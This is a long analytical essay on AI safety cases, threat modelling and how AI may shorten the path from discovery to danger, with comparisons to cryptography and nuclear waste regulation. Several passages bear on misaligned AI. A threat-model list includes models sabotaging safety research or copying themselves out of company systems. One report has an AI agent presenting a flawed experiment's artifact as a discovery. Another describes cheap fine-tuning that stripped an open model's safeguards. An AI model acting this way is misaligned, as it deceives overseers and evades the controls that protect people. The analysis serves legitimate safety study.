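Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, argue that evaluations can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one (*What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*, 2024). Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a model that fails might still have shown the ability with a better prompt, better tools or a different task.

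Their companion paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), lists assumptions that a safety argument based on evaluations requires: that developers have identified all the relevant threats, chosen proxy tasks that correspond to them, and elicited the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart argued that developers could not yet justify many of these assumptions and had no good way to address threats that nobody understands. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require a halt to development whenever evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or the assumptions lack adequate support.

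Anthropic's February assessment fits Barnett and Thiergart's description well. The company had not finished its threat models and did not know what score on the creative biology test would indicate danger, but still concluded that the risk was low. It was open about these gaps, but under Barnett and Thiergart's rule it would have had to stop.

However, the rule is hard to apply to undiscovered hazards. If developers must think of every relevant threat, including those that depend on future science, no developer could meet the requirement, and neither could a chemical company or a university. Shimony warned about this problem, in which a doubt that nobody can specify blocks everything. A more workable rule would require developers to show that they had considered every threat that competent people could describe at the time, and to say what they would do if somebody described a new one.

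Mowshowitz makes a narrower criticism that is harder to answer. In the section of its August report about misaligned AI, Anthropic examined eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's computers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a step in the argument. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but denies that ruling out these eight pathways rules out all others.

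He compares this with testing a model on examples kept out of its training. Success on those examples is much stronger evidence that the model will cope with new ones than success on examples it has already practised. Anthropic knew the eight pathways when it designed its defences, so its success against them is weak evidence that it could handle a ninth. Mowshowitz suggests that the company's monitoring systems should also flag anything they can't explain, even if it matches no known danger. Segrè's story of the Swiss team that saw the pulses from fission and blamed a faulty detector shows why this could help, if somebody follows up the strange results.

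Mowshowitz is more willing to accept a fixed list for biological and chemical weapons, because making a weapon is a practical project with a limited number of bottlenecks, and a developer can check how much a model helps with each. This argument is reasonable for weapons that resemble existing ones, but weaker where a discovery could remove a bottleneck. For example, someone who concluded from the atomic bomb that dangerous technologies need huge factories would not have expected two people to build a gene drive in an ordinary laboratory.

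The companies have practical reasons for concentrating on a few threats. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and says AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each threat also takes a lot of work to test. For Mythos 5.1, the chemical and biological evaluations alone involved panels of experts, a two-day team planning exercise and several automated tests. If Anthropic spread the same effort over fifty vaguer threats, it would probably learn little about any of them.

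These are good reasons for choosing what to test first, but they do not justify a conclusion about total risk. In February, Anthropic wrote that it believed the risks were low "for each of our priority threat models". It then concluded that its continued development and release of AI passed a cost-benefit test for society as a whole. That conclusion also depends on risks from other threat models, which Anthropic did not estimate.

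## Is AI shortening the time from discovery to danger?

Without AI, it took 79 months to get from fission to the atomic bomb and 33 months from CRISPR to a working gene drive. AI could make a dangerous capability arrive sooner by speeding up the enabling discovery, helping someone see what the discovery makes possible, or helping them build the capability. By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI speeds up discovery, at least in mathematics, but much less evidence about the two later stages.

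### A third of the famous problems in six months

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* followed mathematical conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would settle about 0.35 of every 100 open problems in six months. In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

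That is roughly 90 times the old rate. The comparison is imprecise because the two lists contain different problems and AI Impacts warned that its figure was probably biased. But djbinder found that the 32 resolutions outnumbered all those from 1992 to 2025, and that the previous record for a single year was four. The most famous problem resolved was the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are spaced, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal Claude models.

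Many of the other results came from OpenAI, which on 6 October released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which the paper very roughly prices at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so even if every failure cost as much as a success, the total would be only about $1,000 to $11,000 per result.

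Some of the results depended on others in the same release. One paper used two of the other new results to settle whether an algorithm can always determine if an equation has a solution in fractions. In the patent records that Ahmadpoor and Jones studied, each link between one piece of research and the next added time, but here the model had built on its own discoveries before anyone outside OpenAI had read them.

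None of this had produced a practical capability by early October. Leech and colleagues rated one of the most important results, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, as having no practical use, because it mainly removes randomness from algorithms that were already fast. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many things with them, some of practical value. In cryptography, a new algorithm can itself be an attack, but in other fields the recognition interval for these discoveries has only just begun.

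One of the discoveries limits what anyone can discover later. Computers constantly multiply matrices (grids of numbers), including when they train AI models. The school method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n grids, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a method from October with an exponent of 9/4. For n = 1,000, the lower exponent alone would reduce a billion steps to about 5.6 million, but this estimate ignores fixed overheads, which made earlier record-holding methods useless in practice. In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no method can have an exponent below 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

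A safety case could rely on that proof whatever mathematicians discover next. But the proof was possible only because mathematicians had defined exactly what counts as a method for multiplying matrices, and nobody has a comparable definition of every way to make a weapon.

### Good at experiments, weaker at questions

Research involves choosing which experiments to run as well as solving stated problems. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models make these choices in machine learning. On each of eight tasks, the model proposed an experiment, a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, and the model decided what to try next. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the tasks to 24 human experts under the same conditions, and compared how much computing time the model and the best expert needed to reach the same score.

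The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), where efficiency reflects how soon a good answer is reached. Since December 2025 this efficiency had doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate did not accelerate.

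The tasks gave the models a clear score and quick feedback, which real research often lacks. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The strongest experts first repeated the same run to measure how much the results varied, so that they could ignore improvements too small to mean anything. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this.

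Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested models on its own staff's work, which is much less clearly defined. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. An earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), gives an example of the last problem. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, which GPT-6 Astra reported as an important discovery about the models' abilities.

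Other tests show a similar weakness. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to find a new training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gains. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better political science studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

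These findings are compatible with *TasteVal*. The models were good at pursuing a goal they were given and much weaker at deciding what was worth pursuing. That might seem reassuring about the recognition interval, the time it takes somebody to notice that a discovery has a use its discoverers were not looking for.

But recognising a danger may not take much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 of the models' solutions by novelty. It classed none as "Invented", the label for solutions with an essential part that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions were Invented either, and 72% were "Composed", or new combinations of published parts. Composed solutions were also the most common type in the models' more efficient runs. The practical proposals for the atomic bomb and the CRISPR gene drive were arguably Composed too. Frisch and Peierls used a formula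 that Peierls had already published, and Esvelt and colleagues combined CRISPR with Burt's idea.

The search for inventions was also too small to rule out rare ones. The AI labeller checked about 1,600 more experiments from the best runs and again found none. If one experiment in 1,000 had been an invention, a sample that size would still have had a 20% chance of containing none.

### Speeding up fission and gene drives

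The historical intervals show why it matters which stage AI speeds up. Let R be the recognition interval and E the engineering interval. If AI makes recognition r times faster and engineering e times faster, the whole gap becomes

R/r + E/e.

For fission, R was 15 months and E was 64. For gene drives, R was 25 and E was 8.

| | Fission | CRISPR gene drive |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 79 months | 33 months |
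| Recognition ten times faster | 65.5 months | 10.5 months |
| Engineering ten times faster | 21.4 months | 25.8 months |
| Both ten times faster | 7.9 months | 3.3 months |

An AI that instantly recognised what each discovery made possible, but could not help with engineering, would have shortened the time from discovery to danger by only a fifth for fission but by three quarters for gene drives. Faster recognition is therefore most dangerous in fields where building is already easy.

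The tenfold speedup is an illustration, and measured gains are smaller. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of work to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model, Opus 4.6. They were 1.8 times as fast, but the experiment covered a single programming task and compared two AI models rather than people with and without AI. If both historical stages had gone 1.8 times as fast, the gaps would have been about 44 and 18 months.

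Shorter gaps matter for a one-year safety case because a discovery made after the case begins can become a working capability before the case expires only if the gap is shorter than the time remaining. With a gap of 33 months, this cannot happen. With a gap of 10.5 months, it can happen if the discovery comes in the first six weeks, and with a gap of 3.3 months, if it comes in the first 8.7 months.

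More frequent discoveries would make this worse. Suppose a discovery like CRISPR, with a danger that is equally easy to build, comes at random about once every 20 years. The chance of one in an 8.7-month period is about 4%. If AI makes such discoveries ten times as frequent, the chance rises to about 30%. Nobody knows the true rate, but with an increase like this, a developer could renew the same one-year safety case each year for an unchanged model while the case became much less reliable.

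### Materials, generations and information

AI can do little to shorten some of the delays. An atomic bomb needs kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, which factories have to produce. Ted Taylor, a leading American bomb designer, thought there was a very simple way to build one. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) recounts that his published remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them, perhaps because the material was still so hard to get even with much of the design problem solved.

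Experiments on living things take time too. A malaria mosquito needs two to three weeks per generation in the laboratory, so the 25 generations over which Hammond and colleagues watched their gene drive fail would take about a year or longer. Keeping more cages at once would not shorten this, because each generation has to be bred from the one before. An AI might predict the failure and suggest a better target, but researchers would still have to breed the mosquitoes to find out whether it was right.

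Robots help with only part of this. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, working with an automated laboratory, had reduced the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40%. Together they tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. The robots could test thousands of mixtures in each round, but the model had to wait for the results before it could use them to plan the next round. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that computer experiments have the same limit, because more machines allow more experiments per round but not more rounds of learning. However, a round on a computer may take minutes.

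Hazards that need only information have almost none of these delays. A fast method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers would be dangerous as soon as somebody wrote the program. Its discoverer could test it within seconds and copy it to anyone. There would be no factory to inspect or unusual purchase to notice.

A new discovery can also bypass a bottleneck, as CRISPR did for gene drives and plutonium did for the atomic bomb. A safety case that relies on a bottleneck therefore assumes that nobody will make such a discovery, but AI could speed up the search for one.

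### Recipes for ruin

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventing individuals from doing harm and at solving global problems together.

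Bostrom's main example was an alternative history in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Before physicists understood fission, nobody could have ruled this out. A bomb turned out to need rare materials, but that was a fact about nature and not the result of anyone's precautions.

Nielsen calls a black ball of this kind a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people and is cheap and simple enough for small groups to make and use. One of his candidates is mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of normal molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. He argues that an AI far more capable than people could find such recipes much sooner, even if it never acted against its users' wishes. An obedient AI would help a malicious user as readily as anyone else. An AI that refused would protect people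 only as long as malicious users could not get another AI that would help them.

Nielsen doubts that refusals would remain effective. He argues that an understanding of nature deep enough to produce great benefits will also reveal dangers, as quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. He expects armies, and some researchers who put truth first, to want unrestricted systems. Removing restrictions can also be cheap. Nielsen cites an experiment in which the gene drive researcher Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available model much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent. Nielsen therefore worries that much work on alignment, which makes AI systems do what people want, also speeds progress towards dangerous capabilities.

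Nielsen himself thinks the best reply is that societies usually notice smaller problems first and deal with them before they grow. He accepts that this has worked for thousands of technologies. It worked for CFCs partly because the damage built up slowly enough to allow for the 13 years between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to limit the chemicals. Nielsen expects the approach to fail if AI improves faster than institutions can adapt, or if a simple weapon turns out to be very hard to defend against.

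A faster search can find a recipe for ruin, meaning a cheap and simple route to catastrophe, only if one exists. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence that AI can search some fields very quickly, but they provide almost no evidence about whether such a recipe exists. If one does, people who would otherwise have had a century to prepare might have only a few years.

### A century of progress in a decade

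In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. AI research effort is growing much faster than the number of human researchers, so progress could speed up sharply once AI effort becomes comparable to human effort. They asked readers to imagine the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving in ten years. At that speed, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours, leaving decision-makers, who would still need sleep, much less time to respond.

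*TasteVal* gives this view some support, at least for AI research. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, the estimated probability that better research judgement alone would set off runaway AI progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call the result a naive extrapolation and warn that progress might slow if it came to depend on truly new ideas.

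Slow institutions can delay a danger as well as the response to it. Of the 64 months it took to build the bomb, 22 passed before Roosevelt approved production. If AI had sped up only the remaining 42 months of work tenfold, the bomb would still have taken about 26 months. But Gantz and Bier could breed yellow flies without waiting for a decision like Roosevelt's. When a small group can produce a hazard, slow decisions mostly delay the people trying to stop it.

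The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, treats progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications and their adoption as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity barely raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

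Narayanan and Kapoor also compare the game-playing program AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve with practice. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their mistakes can kill people. New knowledge in medicine or economics may require experiments on people, which societies will rightly limit. The essay allows for arbitrarily fast progress in AI methods, so the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute it.

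These limits constrain beneficial uses much more than harmful ones. A new drug must be safe for millions of patients and satisfy regulators, doctors and insurers. Someone who wants to cause a disaster may need to succeed only once and can ignore the rules on experiments. A gene drive does not need wide adoption, because it spreads by itself.

Still, attackers also need their weapons to work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, including trained scientists, and some of its leaders wanted to bring about the apocalypse. Nielsen quotes a historian as saying that police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly cite the difference as an example of how hard it is to turn a capability into an effective application. Nielsen worries that AI could supply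 the competence such groups have lacked.

### Faster defences

AI can also help people prevent harm, most clearly in software. *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They're just not evenly distributed* (Saxe, 2026) tracks flaws that let a stranger break into a company's internet-facing systems without a password or any mistake by a user. Researchers published about 126 of these per quarter in 2025 and 617 between July and September 2026, largely because defenders were using AI to look for them. Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple spent heavily on fixing their products and prevented mass exploitation, but attackers exploited flaws elsewhere before anyone fixed them.

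A modest improvement in defence can sometimes offset a very large increase in attacks. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, finds this in a mathematical study of attackers who vary their methods and learn from experience. As a simpler example, suppose each layer of defence stops 90% of attempts and the layers fail independently. With three layers, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If AI lets attackers make ten times as many attempts, a fourth layer brings the number of successes back to what it was. But the layers might all depend on the same mistaken belief, as the inspections and metal straps on the Aloha aircraft did.

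In biology, defenders have to run the same slow experiments as everyone else, and also follow rules that attackers can ignore. Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it 11 months later, after trials on tens of thousands of people. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. If AI shortened the gap from discovery to weapon to 3.3 months and trials still took most of a year, the weapon would be ready before the vaccine, even if defenders began work on the day of the discovery.

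Some defences do not depend on knowing the threat. Filters that remove particles from indoor air work against many airborne germs, including ones nobody has identified, but they have to be in place beforehand.

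## How do other fields make safety claims that must outlast present knowledge?

A hospital's encrypted patient records must stay secret for decades, and plutonium in nuclear waste stays dangerous for far longer. A company selling a new drug may face claims from people who fall ill years later. In each case, somebody has to call something safe today, knowing that scientists will learn more. Cryptographers, waste regulators and lawyers handle this differently, but none of them tries to predict discoveries.

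### Security that depends on a hard problem

Cryptographers can rarely prove that nobody will ever break a system. Instead, they prove that breaking it would be at least as hard as solving some mathematical problem, and assume that the problem is hard. In 1979 Michael Rabin published one of the first proofs of this kind, for a system similar to RSA.

To encrypt a number in Rabin's system, the sender squares it, divides by a public number N and sends the remainder. N is the product of two secret primes. The recipient has to work out which number the sender squared, which is easy for anyone who knows the primes. Rabin showed that anyone who could do it without knowing the primes could also find them.

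For example, if N is 77, which is 7 × 11, we might pick the number 10. Its square is 100, which leaves 23 when divided by 77. We give 23 to someone who can break the system, and they return one of the four numbers below 77 whose squares leave 23 (10, 32, 45 or 67), without knowing which one we picked. If the answer is 45, we subtract 10 and get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If it is 32, we get 22, which shares the factor 11. The other two answers don't help, so each attempt has a one in two chance of revealing the primes. The chance that 20 attempts all fail is less than one in a million.

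Rabin's proof therefore has the form "if factoring is hard, then breaking this system is hard". No later discovery can make that statement false, but one can make its premise false. Shor's quantum algorithm does this by making factoring easy for anyone with a large enough quantum computer.

For Rabin's system, a fast way to factor would also be a fast way to read messages. Many other security proofs work in only one direction. If the problem behind one of them turns out to be easy, the proof no longer shows that the system is safe, but an attacker may still not know how to break it.

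### The hour that broke SIKE

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers to propose replacements for RSA and other systems that a quantum computer could break. One proposal, SIKE, hid its secret in a map between two elliptic curves, a kind of equation that cryptographers already used widely. David Jao and Luca De Feo had published the underlying method in 2011. In early July 2022 NIST kept SIKE on a short list of candidates for further study.

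Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovered the secret key of SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Breaking that version was supposed to be as hard as trying all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ keys of a standard cipher. A processor core performs roughly 10¹³ basic steps in an hour, so the estimate of SIKE's strength was too high by a factor of about 10²⁵.

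The attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before Jao and De Feo described their method. SIKE had to reveal where the secret map sent certain points so that two people could agree on a key. Cryptographers knew that this extra information might help an attacker and had recorded this as an open question, but it took 11 years for somebody to connect it with Kani's theorem. The working program appeared together with the idea, so the public record shows no delay between them.

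The break did little harm because SIKE was not yet a standard. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on real web traffic in 2019, but combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have needed to break both.

### Two refuted hypotheses and a tiny speed-up

Computer scientists use similar assumptions to explain why nobody has found faster methods for certain problems. In the 3SUM problem, a computer must decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, the computer must find the shortest route between every pair of n places, which takes about n³ steps. After decades of failing to lower either exponent, researchers hypothesized that no method could. They then proved that many other problems are hard if these two are.

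*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Anthropic's Claude discovered the underlying algorithm, which the two researchers then simplified and strengthened. They had earlier tried similar approaches without success.

The practical gain is tiny. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent saves less than 2% of the steps, even ignoring overheads. A 3SUM problem would need 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁷⁶, for the lower exponent to halve the number of steps, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

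The conditional proofs remained valid. Researchers had proved that a faster method for a problem about triangles in networks would give faster methods for 3SUM and shortest paths, and took this as a sign that the triangle problem was hard. Many came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. When Claude found a fast method for a version of it, the same proofs gave faster methods for many problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that the hypotheses "were made to be tested" and call this a success for their field.

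Some unconditional results also survived. Mathematicians had proved that any method that solves 3SUM using only a certain simple kind of comparison needs about n² steps. That is still true, but the new algorithm also uses other operations, and a proof about one kind of method doesn't limit what other kinds can do.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not refute a third well-known hypothesis, the strong exponential time hypothesis, which is about how fast a computer can decide whether a logical formula has a solution. OpenAI refuted it soon afterwards by refuting a weaker hypothesis that follows from it. Researchers then used OpenAI's result to build slightly faster attacks on some encryption.

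For safety, the size of an improvement matters as much as the fact that an assumption is false. A change of 0.0008 in an exponent would hardly weaken an encryption key, while SIKE lost all its protection. But small improvements can be the first of many. The first improvement to matrix multiplication, in 1969, lowered the exponent only from 3 to about 2.81, and later ones have lowered it to 9/4.

### What Anthropic found about lattices

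Most of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In a typical lattice problem, called learning with errors, an attacker has to find a set of unknown whole numbers from many equations that share them. Routine algebra would solve the equations if they were exact, but each contains a small, deliberate error.

The equations take up a lot of space, so designers often give them a repeating structure. A 256-by-256 block of unrelated numbers has 65,536 entries. In a structured lattice, the first 256 numbers determine the rest. This makes keys much smaller but also gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

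Some cryptographers had long distrusted such patterns. In 2012 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev proved strong guarantees for one structured problem, assuming that problems about "ideal" lattices, which are highly structured, are hard to solve. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), attacks have since damaged ideal lattices so much that no expert would recommend relying on them. Even if the 2012 proof is flawless, someone who remembered only that the system was "provably secure" would not know that its premise had become doubtful.

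On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, found by its AI models. Cryptographers had believed that the number of steps an attack needed would grow exponentially with the lattice's size n, roughly as 2ⁿ. For lattices of a fixed shape, the number of steps in the new attack grows much more slowly, as n raised to a multiple of log n. If we ignore all hidden factors, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the old estimate from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹² steps and the new one from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

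The hidden factors are enormous, however. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest versions of NIST's standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far from practical. The new attack gains its advantage as n grows, and stronger versions of the standards also add more blocks while keeping each at n = 256.

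CIRG expects others to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for them. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the company saw no real-world risk to present security.

NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster, because a far smaller quantum computer would be enough to break older systems such as RSA, and said it urgently needed to re-evaluate its projections given what AI could now do. The day before, US security agencies had warned that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as seeing no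 "immediate and widespread threat".

These events change how much a problem's age should reassure anyone. The main evidence that a problem is hard is that good people have tried and failed to solve it. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a system that has never failed gives a crude idea of what happens when those efforts speed up. After t years without a failure, the chance of s more is t/(t + s). If a problem has stayed unsolved through 30 years of effort, its chance of staying unsolved for three more years at the same pace is 30/33, or 91%. If AI makes the effort ten times as intense, those three years contain another 30 years' worth, and the chance falls to 50%. Attempts at a proof are not random trials, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the change.

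CIRG therefore asks AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break, and how much effort went into trying, as well as their successes. In July, for instance, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. A published list of schemes that withstood an equally determined attempt would have given users some evidence about which ones to trust.

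### Planning to replace the algorithm

Since any assumption may fail, cryptographers try to build systems in which an algorithm is easy to replace. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to change algorithms in software, hardware and infrastructure while keeping systems secure and running. For example, two computers opening a connection might first exchange lists of supported algorithms and choose the best one they share. An operator can then remove a broken algorithm from the list without redesigning the rest of the system.

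Replacement works well when the warning comes early. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a theoretical weakness in SHA-1, a function that websites used to prove their identity. Nobody demonstrated a practical attack until 2017, so careful operators had 12 years to switch, whereas SIKE's users would have had no time. CIRG therefore also recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that one can fail without exposing the data.

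Even a quick replacement cannot protect messages already recorded, because an attacker can store encrypted traffic today and read it after a later discovery. If a hospital's records must stay secret for 25 years and it needs 10 years to change its systems, the last records it encrypts with the old algorithm will depend on that algorithm until 35 years from now. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner et al., 2026), which set out NIST's plan for the move in October, covers digital signatures as well as encryption. Signatures are usually easier to protect after such a discovery, because a forger needs the broken algorithm to still be in use.

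### Limiting doses for a million years

Nobody can replace the rock around a nuclear waste repository. Plutonium-239, which is common in the waste, loses half its radioactivity in about 24,000 years, so three quarters remains after 10,000 years. Engineers therefore have to argue, before the repository closes, that it will protect people for much longer than written records have existed.

The United States planned to bury spent reactor fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, but the government stopped funding the project a few years later. eCFR's *Postclosure Public Health and Environmental Standards*, the federal rules for the site, required the department to show that a hypothetical person living nearby would receive no more than 0.15 millisieverts of radiation a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal, and no more than 1 millisievert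 a year from then until a million years after disposal.

The first limit is about a twentieth of what a typical American receives from natural sources. In the Federal Register (2001), where the US government publishes its rules, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a sievert spread over time causes a fatal cancer in 5.75% of people. At that rate, a year's dose at the limit carries a risk of

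0.00015 × 0.0575 ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁶,

or about 1 in 116,000.

The rules require a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will meet the limits, because absolute proof is impossible. The department must consider earthquakes, volcanoes and changes in climate, but may leave out natural events with less than a 1 in 100 million chance per year, which is about a 1 in 10,000 chance over 10,000 years.

The rules let the geology change, but the department must not project "increases or decreases of human knowledge or technology" and has to assume that both stay as they were when it applied for the licence. The hypothetical neighbour eats what people in the nearby Amargosa Valley eat now and drinks two litres of local well water a day.

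### Why regulators left out future knowledge

In 1995 the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked for advice, concluded that scientific analysis cannot predict how future societies will live. Somebody had to choose those assumptions as a matter of policy, and the academy thought this should be done through a public rule-making process. The regulators did not claim that new knowledge was unlikely or would have little effect.

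A similar rule applies to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository in a salt formation in New Mexico for waste from making nuclear weapons. Its assessors must assume that future conditions will be the same as today's, except for geology, groundwater and climate. EPA's *Recertification CARD No. 25* explains that the rule is meant to avoid "unverifiable and unbounded speculation" about society and science, which the agency had found no acceptable way to predict. The Department of Energy used the rule to exclude 16 topics, including archaeological digs, tunnelling, fish farming, damage to the ozone layer and technological developments in general.

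A good argument for this rule, besides convenience, is that it excludes helpful discoveries as well as harmful ones. The department therefore cannot argue that leaks will not matter because doctors will have cured cancer by then. Without the rule, each side could invent a future that suited its case, and nobody could check either one.

The rule for Yucca Mountain also shows how to examine a danger without estimating its probability. The academy found no scientific way to predict whether people would drill into the waste over 10,000 years. The regulators therefore told the department to assume that someone would drill with today's methods, straight through a damaged waste container and into the groundwater. The dose from that accident must stay within the same limits. This tests the repository's resilience to a mistake, but only to one that people can already imagine.

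The weakness of this approach is that it leaves the excluded question unanswered. The Federal Register notes that scientists' estimates of the cancer risk from low doses roughly tripled between 1972 and 1990 because of new studies of atomic bomb survivors. If later studies tripled the estimate again, a dose at the 0.15 millisievert limit would carry a risk of about 1 in 39,000, and the department could still truthfully say that the repository complied.

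Regulators can accept this partly because the amount of waste is fixed, it becomes less radioactive every year, and most discoveries about rock or medicine would not make it travel faster. The result is still a claim about the repository under present knowledge, not an estimate of the total risk to people in the year 12,000.

### Bringing the present up to date

While WIPP is open, the Department of Energy must apply for recertification every five years. According to EPA's *WIPP Certification and Recertification*, the agency first certified the site in 1998 and recertified it in 2006, 2010, 2017 and 2022. Each application is based on conditions when the department prepares it, which moves the knowledge date forward. In its latest decision, EPA (2022) listed analyses that the department should improve for the next application.

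The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a US nuclear waste repository, lies in an oil region, and its assessors have to estimate how often drillers will hit the waste, based on the past century of drilling. In its first application, in 1996, the Department of Energy used a rate of about 47 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. By the 2019 application the rate had risen to about 99, after horizontal drilling had made the region's shale profitable. The rules barred the 1996 assessors from guessing at such a change, but required later assessors to include it once it had happened.

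The updates can be slow. In 2023 the EPA agreed to count the five years from the date it last declared an application complete, and set a deadline of 26 November 2026 for the next one. The previous application was from March 2019, so the official "present" could be more than seven and a half years old before the department replaced it. Recertification also ends when the repository closes, and the last assessment must then cover the rest of the 10,000 years.

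WIPP's worst accident so far involved no new science. In February 2014 a drum burst underground because workers at Los Alamos National Laboratory had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. WIPP stopped accepting shipments for about three years. New Mexico can also act between the federal reviews. ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026) reports that the state moved on 4 December to revoke one of WIPP's permits, aiming to pressure the federal government into clearing old drums from Los Alamos. WIPP will stay open while the state drafts a new permit.

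### A defect that nobody could have discovered

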